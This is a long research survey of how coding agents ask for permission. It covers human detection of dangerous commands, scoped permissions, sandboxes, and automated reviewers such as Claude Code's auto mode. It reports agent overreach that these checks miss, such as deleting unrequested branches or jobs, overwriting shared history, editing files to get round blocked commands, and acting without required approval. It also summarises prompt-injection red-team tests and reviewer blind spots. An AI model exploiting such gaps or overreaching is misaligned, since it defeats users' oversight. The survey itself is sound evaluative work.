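To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points either way. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

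The company published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers do badly. The announcement doesn't describe the method in full. An independent replication would be stronger evidence.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who could lose unsaved work may look harder at a deletion, and the laboratory setting seems to have affected one of the earlier browser-warning studies in the same way. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. They also met a dangerous command within one session, whereas a real user might go weeks without one. The detection rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

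Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is consistent with two explanations. About one tester in seven may read everything and would catch nearly every such command, or all of them may read now and then and would each catch about one in seven. Only in the first case could a company find its careful reviewers and give them the important decisions.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, like Claude Code's users, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. If they refused 10% of harmless commands, most of the 143 refusals might have happened even without the danger.

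The decline over a session is the hardest result to interpret, because the announcement doesn't explain how the timing of the dangerous prompt was chosen. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while 40% are hurried and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If only the hurried testers get through 50 prompts, the detection rate at that point is 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed. The Android experiment with students is good reason to expect some real decline, but the fall from 17% to 5% may overstate it.

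### When people expect threats

People do much better when they know what they are looking for. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

The players knew that the game contained threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. When they made a mistake, they also lost points and the game froze for a few seconds, feedback that an agent's user rarely gets. The gap between 66% and 13.6% suggests that the testers' low score wasn't due only to a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't measure the effect of expecting danger, because the game's commands and players differed from those in Anthropic's study.

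Some threats were much easier to spot than others:

| Kind of command | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a new scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. The game displayed its script in a log just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside address. Players missed this command and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran outside code. A host that discovers what a script does should therefore show the effect in the prompt itself, not in a nearby log.

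About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output, 45% of the time. Claude Code's users can't be blocking harmless calls this often. They refuse only 3% of calls overall, and when harmful calls are rare, that is almost the same as the refusal rate for harmless calls.

### What developers say they approve

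An approval click doesn't record how closely someone reviewed the action, but people can report this in a survey. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of whom used more than one. Asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type.

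That total overstates how general the habit is. For individual types of request, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Respondents therefore seem to check some requests more carefully than others, as the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also reported.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully didn't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for unreviewed actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were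 less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

Developers who knew about the danger didn't report closer review either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. Warning users about incidents may therefore do little to make them more attentive.

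The volunteers described their own behaviour and decided for themselves what counted as close review. Someone who approves by reflex may not remember doing it, so the true shares could be higher.

### Sessions without prompts

Users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in bypass mode, which has no permission prompts and so gives them no chance to refuse a tool call. Anthropic published that figure a week before auto mode became the default, so the share may have changed since.

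In those sessions, *a* in the earlier formula is zero. If harmful calls were spread evenly over all sessions and users caught 13.6% of them wherever prompts appeared, prompts would stop about 10% of all harmful calls, even with perfect displays and agents that always respected a refusal. Broad allow rules would lower that share further.

According to Zhong and colleagues, users who turn prompts off accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. This is consent fatigue, but these users change a setting instead of clicking without reading. Their response is arguably more honest, since they at least know that nobody is checking. But it also removes the occasional refusal that an inattentive user would still have made.

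### Fatigue or a change of method

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Fatigue would explain this rise, but more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

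Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

But interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt it. The study doesn't report refusals, so we can't add them to interruptions to find out whether users stop the agent more or less often overall. If users refused 3% of prompts, there would be a refusal in about 6% of turns with two prompts and 26% of turns with ten. The four-point rise in interruptions could make up for much of the 6% but little of the 26%.

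The reasons people gave for interrupting also have little to do with danger. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
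| The requirements had changed | 5% |

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users watching for the first problem may also notice the second, but an agent can send an email or delete a folder before they can stop it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls made through its API are irreversible, so monitoring may be adequate for most calls but fail for the irreversible ones, which matter most.

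The differences between new and experienced users may not come from experience alone. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default.

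Other data are inconclusive. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That looks more like growing trust than closer monitoring, although the trust may have been justified. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted a stable 4.5% of turns over time. But new developers kept joining the dataset, so interruptions could have risen among experienced developers without changing the average. Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46% of turns, so they were not passive, but the agent's actions had already run by then.

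Both explanations can be true of the same person. A developer may turn prompts off because they are tiresome, then watch the agent because they still care about the result. A better test would compare how often experienced and new users stop a harmful action before it finishes.

### What a sound measurement would record

Decision times would help show whether users read requests before approving them or approve by reflex, but Anthropic doesn't publish them alongside its approval rates. The autonomy study's median of 45 seconds is how long Claude works in a turn, not how long a user takes to answer an approval prompt. The ledger study timed its volunteers' decisions, but they had no other task, so their times may not match those of users who are busy with other work.

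Approval rates from other vendors also seem hard to find. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, publishes figures on how many tokens (units of text) its users use and how many agents they run at once. Zed's *Agent Metrics* covers how long turns take and how often they fail. Neither set of figures shows whether users read what they approve. The vendors may well record how users answer approval prompts without publishing the data.

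A vendor that wanted to measure vigilance would need to record more than the answer:

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The call, and the prompt as displayed | Whether the user could have seen the harm |
| The time from display to answer | Whether the user had time to read it |
| The number of prompts already answered that day | Whether attention falls with repetition |
| An independent grade for a random sample of approved and refused calls | The detection rate and the rate of false refusals |
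| What the agent did after a refusal | Whether the refusal held |
| The sessions and calls with no prompt | How much the prompts cover |

Short decision times are more informative than long ones. At four words a second, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so a user who approves it in one second hasn't read it all. If approval takes two minutes, the user may have studied the call or been away from the screen. Short times are less informative for familiar prompts, because a developer can recognise `npm test` at a glance.

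Grading real calls would also take a lot of work if few of them are harmful. To find about 100 harmful calls, a vendor would have to grade 20,000 if 0.5% were harmful, or a million if one in 10,000 were.

With users' consent, a vendor could measure detection more cheaply by occasionally showing a dangerous test command during real work and making sure that it never runs. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this would test people working with their own files, which they care about. The host should choose the moment at random and show each person several such commands over several weeks, so that the vendor can compare each person's responses with one another. The vendor should also report how often the same people refuse harmless calls.

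The tests could change the behaviour they measure. A user who approves a dangerous command and later learns it was a test may then read more carefully, or may assume the next strange command is also a test. To check for this, the vendor could give some users only one test prompt, late in the study, and compare their answers with those of users who had already seen several.

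## Standing permissions with limits

If users catch few of the dangerous calls they are shown, a host could ask them for fewer decisions by offering standing permissions, which let one answer cover many later calls. The host shows no prompt for calls within a permission's limits, so *a* in the earlier formula is zero for those calls, and the user's protection depends on how well the limits were chosen.

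### What an approval can limit

A reusable approval can restrict much more than the tool:

| Limit | Example | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` only | Deleting mail |
| Recipient | Dana, with no copies to others | A blind copy to an outsider |
| Other arguments | No attachments | Sending a confidential file |
| Amount | $50 per payment, $200 in total | One large purchase, or many small ones |
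| Folder | Files in `reports` | Reading medical letters |
| Number of uses | Five emails | A flood of messages |
| Duration | Until midnight | Use of a forgotten permission next year |
| Task | While preparing the quarterly report | Reuse for an unrelated job |

Some limits need to be combined with others. If a permission caps each payment at $50 but doesn't cap the total, an agent could make a hundred $50 payments. A limit to one task is the hardest to enforce, because the host has to work out which task each call belongs to and can't rely on what the agent reports. Ending the permission when the session ends is a rough substitute.

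Suppose a user can choose between "always allow email" and permission to email Dana today without attachments:

| Proposed email | "Always allow email" | Dana, today, no attachments |
|---|---|---|
| A short update to Dana this afternoon | Runs | Runs |
| The same update, with a blind copy to an outsider | Runs | Prompt |
| The quarterly report, attached, to Dana | Runs | Prompt |
| An update to Dana next week | Runs | Prompt |
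| A client list pasted into a message to Dana | Runs | Runs |

Neither permission restricts the text of an email, so the gap in the last row remains. But the narrow permission removes most of the prompts. If the agent sends 20 emails today and 15 are plain messages to Dana, the user answers 6 prompts instead of 20: one to create the permission and five for the other emails.

### How existing systems let users set limits

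Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions. For each one they asked how the user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that, and how it enforces them. Some proposals fall into more than one category:

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Specification | Ordinary language (6), fixed options such as "always" or "never" (5), nothing for the user to specify (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), the user's own code (1) |
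| Derivation | Use the user's policy as it stands (9), predict it with AI (7), translate it with AI (4), translate it by fixed steps (2), none (1) |
| Enforcement | Automatic checks without AI (12), checking code written by AI (4), a judgement by AI (3), the user (3), the tool's provider (1), none (1) |

Researchers mostly wanted three things: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three. Precise rules tend to take a lot of work to write, and a model that translates "don't share anything private" into rules can mistranslate it.

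Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's answers but give no way to reverse what they have learned. A user who allows emails to Dana today may regret it if they can't withdraw the permission when Dana changes jobs.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic decisions they could not see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

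In the Claude chatbot, the reviewers set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was marked as not requiring approval. The reviewers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Cowork, a new session started without earlier permissions, but a reopened session kept its permission to delete files. These products are closed and change often, so the details may be out of date.

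### Asking only when a call goes further

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that sits between the host and its MCP servers. It treats an approval as a boundary and prompts the user again only when a call crosses it. In the paper's main example, an agent answering a product enquiry tries to search for prices in `/project/sales/`.

1. A language model describes the call in four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (such as read, write or delete).
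2. A rule engine, which uses no AI, compares the description with what the user has already allowed or forbidden.
3. If a prohibition covers the call, ConLeash blocks it. If an earlier approval covers it, the call runs.
4. Otherwise the user gets a prompt with several widths of permission, such as this file only or the whole `sales` folder.
5. ConLeash stores the answer as a rule and applies it to later calls.

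An earlier approval covers a call only if the call is no broader in any of the four parts. With ⊑ for "is no broader than", the test is

call ⊑ rule ⟺ source ⊑ source′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

where the marked terms belong to the rule. If the user has allowed reading in the `sales` folder, the agent can read another price list there without asking. Overwriting that list fails the test on effects, and searching `/home/` fails on the source, so both lead to a new prompt.

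ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from call to call. In the example, the user first forbids the agent to send outsiders any file that isn't in `/project/`. The agent later finds a sensitive file in `/home/`, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The archive inherits the file's label, so ConLeash blocks the email even though the user has approved the email tool.

ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps across 984 test sequences. But a model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the right answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score measures how faithfully the program follows its design, not whether people would want its decisions. The advertised delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the rule engine. The language model takes another 4.69 seconds to describe the call, unless the system has prepared the description in advance.

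The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary as ConLeash defines it, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. "Always allow" caught none because it ignores a call's arguments. Many of the crossings were probably harmless, and at that rate a developer would still see a prompt on about one call in five.

### What 16 people did with scoped choices

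Li and colleagues then had 16 people try ConLeash and a conventional prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". Each person did three tasks with each system, using recorded agent actions. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Reuse of earlier approvals let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

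Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. They may have granted some of the lasting permissions in ConLeash out of the same habit. But carelessly granting access to one folder does less damage than granting access to the whole disk, so limiting the scope of permissions helps even if people don't become more careful.

The main results describe how people granted permissions. They don't establish that people refused more of the harmful calls when ConLeash asked about them, and protection depends on those refusals. The 41.9% figure also comes from short tasks, most of which contained deliberate violations, so reuse could be higher in a long, ordinary working day.

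In three further tasks with a live agent, participants wrote their own prohibitions in plain words. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

ConLeash's rules also have gaps. They can restrict emails to one recipient and limit which files the agent may attach, but they can't express "allow for today", so ConLeash could enforce only part of the narrow permission for Dana. In the tests, it also failed to enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events, because its rules couldn't distinguish internal from external addresses. ConLeash also assumes that MCP servers are honest.

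### When people write their own rules

ConLeash builds rules from answers given during the work. Yan studied people who set their rules beforehand, and the result was discouraging.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight needed actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

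| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model allowed or asked (44) | Set their own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules removed about seven prompts per person, though the time saved could have been due to chance.

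The rules themselves explain little of the extra overreach, because most of them decided nothing:

| Rule chosen | Number of rules | Overreach actions covered | Executed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people approved 133 at the prompt. The middle option, "ask", is less cautious than it looks because it only postpones the decision.

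### Why the rules protected so little

It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more. They saw the same descriptions as everyone else, but their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions. For reading private messages, it was 74%, compared with 35% among people who were asked to approve every action.

Selection may explain part of the gap, because strict people chose "never" and the prompts went mostly to lenient people. But it can't explain all of it. Even counting the actions that rules decided automatically, 60% of all overreach went ahead, compared with 40% for people who had to approve every action. Having fewer prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since the group with the model saw about as many.

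People may have felt that the rules they set had already dealt with the danger, so any request that still reached them was probably fine. The study didn't collect their reasons, so this is only a guess. It would fit with their ratings of control, which were as high as the other groups'.

Participants also did not always stick to their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example, had chosen "ask" as the rule, and then received a prompt to approve the matching action. They approved it in 24 of these cases.

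Some of this may have been a reasonable change of mind. Yan counted an action as overreach if the original request didn't include it, but a user can decide that $12 travel insurance is a good idea. Thirty-one people were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them did. Users who blocked less overreach therefore didn't necessarily suffer more harm, and nobody in the simulation could lose money or data.

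The study is also weak evidence against narrower permissions, because it didn't test any. The spending category covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" was too loose and "never" too strict. A rule such as "up to $40 for transport" could have separated them. Broad categories don't fully explain the group's results, though. Both private-data actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate that day, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Had all 35 chosen "never" for private data, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, still slightly less than people who were asked to approve every action.

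Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them leaves 16 people in the group and a similar gap of 25.0 points. The evidence seems solid, for this design over one short session, that a standing rule can't protect people who make every decision themselves.

### Predicting the user's answer

Instead of asking people to write rules, a host could learn from their earlier choices. Yan suggests a modest version in which, if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the host asks the user to confirm a rule for that recipient.

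In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further and had a model make the decision. They asked about 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. People could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. The model then predicted each person's new answers from their earlier ones and from the choices of people with similar histories.

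The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, but acting on them would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. Accuracy rose to 94.4% among confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so a host that acted only on them would still have to ask the user about roughly three quarters of requests.

Two features of the test make the 85.1% less impressive. The researchers kept only "always" and "never" answers, excluding the roughly half of all answers in which users wanted to be asked again. Of the remaining answers, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. The model scored 66.9% with no history from the user and 77.7% with the user's answers to one to four earlier requests, so most of its predictive ability came from the individual's own answers.

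A more basic objection is that past approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Suppose a user approves 93% of prompts, roughly the rate in Anthropic's usage data, and reads few of them. A model that approved everything would predict that user's decisions with 93% accuracy, but it would never stop a harmful call, even one the user would have refused.

The study gives this objection some support. In it, 97.0% of participants shared more than a task required at least once. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed the data it asked for, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Fatigue probably wasn't the cause, since the survey asked 20 questions and warned participants to be careful. Approvals given late in a working day are likely to be worse training material.

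A host could give more weight to refusals, which take more deliberate effort, or ignore answers given faster than anyone could read the prompt. It could also require the user to confirm each new rule, as Yan suggests, but that helps only if the confirmation looks different from the prompts the user has been clicking through.

### Sandboxes as standing limits

A sandbox is also a standing permission. The user or the vendor decides once which folders and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces that choice whether or not the user is paying attention.

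Anthropic introduced a sandbox in Claude Code partly to address approval fatigue (InfoQ, 2025). Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits need no prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The figure comes from the vendor's staff, and it counts prompts rather than the harm the sandbox prevented.

Anthropic has since said that its engineers have put the most effort into limiting what an agent is able to do, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened in this area.

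The limits deal with places, not purposes. Suppose a sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and contact only a site that hosts code:

| Action | What happens | What the sandbox can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| A command deletes files in another project | Blocked | |
| A command contacts an unknown address | Blocked, or the user gets a prompt | |
| `make clean` deletes the project's source code | Runs | Whether the user wanted those files |
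| A command uploads private code to a stranger's account on the allowed site | Runs | Whose account it is |
| The agent emails the report to the wrong Dana through an MCP server | Outside the sandbox | Anything about the email |

The fourth case is a weakness of any sandbox with network access, which Anthropic warns can leak whatever the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

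The last case depends on what the sandbox encloses. Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks all run outside its built-in sandbox. A user can isolate them from the rest of the computer by running all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine. But a mail assistant still needs access to the mail service, and the operating system can't tell one recipient from another in the traffic it lets through. The host or the mail service itself has to limit the recipients.

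## Automated reviewers in place of the user

Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts but don't cover every call. The host can ask the user about the remaining calls, run them without asking, or let a model decide.

"Auto-approve" can mean either running calls without a check or having a second model check them. In Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still block calls, but almost everything else runs without a check, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Codex's Full Access mode also removes the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, a second model, the automated reviewer, decides whether a proposed call may run. Its detection rate replaces the user's as *r* in the earlier formula.

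### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic published the design in March 2026. A call goes through up to four steps:

1. **Rules.** Deny rules block the call and explicit ask rules still prompt the user, as Anthropic explains in its configuration guide. Calls that match a narrow allow rule run, as do read-only tools and file edits inside the project.
2. **A fast filter.** The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
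3. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter flags the call, the reviewer considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. **Refusal.** If the reviewer still objects, the host blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. The agent should then look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

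The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, or sending data to a service the user never named. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. Under its instructions, "can we fix this?" is a question and does not authorise a fix.

A separate check scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds one. The reviewer also examines tasks that the agent hands to a subagent, because the subagent's own reviewer would otherwise treat the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user.

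### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanation

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. An agent's explanation can mislead a human reviewer in the same way. The host also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

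Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

An automated reviewer can miss the agent's mistakes when it lacks information the agent had. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to their manager, Dana, and the agent finds two Danas in the address book and picks the wrong one. The reviewer sees the request and the chosen address, but not the address book, so it can't tell which Dana is the manager.

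The reviewer has a similar problem with scripts. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can judge the script because its text is in an earlier call. If the script was already in the project, the reviewer can't see its contents, because they appear only in the result of reading the file, and the host has removed that result.

### The first published error rates

A reviewer can block a harmless call (a false positive) or allow a harmful one (a false negative). Anthropic measured both on three sets of calls:

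| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Harmful calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful calls that the filter had caught.

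The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary users and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on those cases.

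In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the shared history. The reviewer treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

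Even if the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless calls, most of its blocks can be mistakes. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, then for every 10,000 calls the reviewer would block about 40 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 harmful ones, so only about one block in 49 would prevent harm. The software company Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 26 calls, all harmless, would still have a 10% chance of at least one block.

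### The comparison with manual approval

For the August experiment, in which testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%, Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The other numbers follow from that:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either auto mode or the tester refused would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they helped least where auto mode failed. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few of them could account for this difference.

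The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the sessions on the harm scale described earlier. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or easier tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, which would reverse the result.

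### Outside tests that Anthropic arranged

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

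Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The absence of successful attacks with auto mode on is therefore better evidence for the models than for the reviewer. In Codex, the reviewer cut successful attacks by about 69%, although OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

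Zero successful attacks in only 72 scenarios is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios. A fixed set of scenarios can't cover attacks by somebody who studies the product, either. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported on 26 August an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

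### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where the environment also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. Each request has a fixed list of permitted targets, so the researchers could check every action against it.

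| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review, and 51 of them were harmful. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them. Users can review such edits later through version control, but that helps little if an edit has already changed a running system. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, since it keeps the records of every job and stored file inside the project folder.

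As Ji and colleagues say, the 81% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which rarely happens in ordinary work. They also tested only one model, Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once, using the version of auto mode available in April. Claude Opus judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

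Still, two of the four tasks closely resemble incidents that Anthropic says auto mode should block. In one incident, an agent guessed which job "cancel my job" meant, and the other was the deletion of shared branches. In AmPermBench, auto mode missed 17 of 32 harmful job cancellations and 17 of 22 harmful branch deletions. This fits Anthropic's finding that the reviewer has most trouble judging consent. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which seems unhelpful when a question would settle what the user meant.

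Wu and colleagues included auto mode in their tests of Caper, the system that runs a command in a sandbox before judging it. In one task, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the command was exactly what the user had requested. In tasks where a project's own tools hid the harm, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced the reviewer in Claude Code. On a broader benchmark, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on other companies' models, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use.

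### Codex's Auto-review

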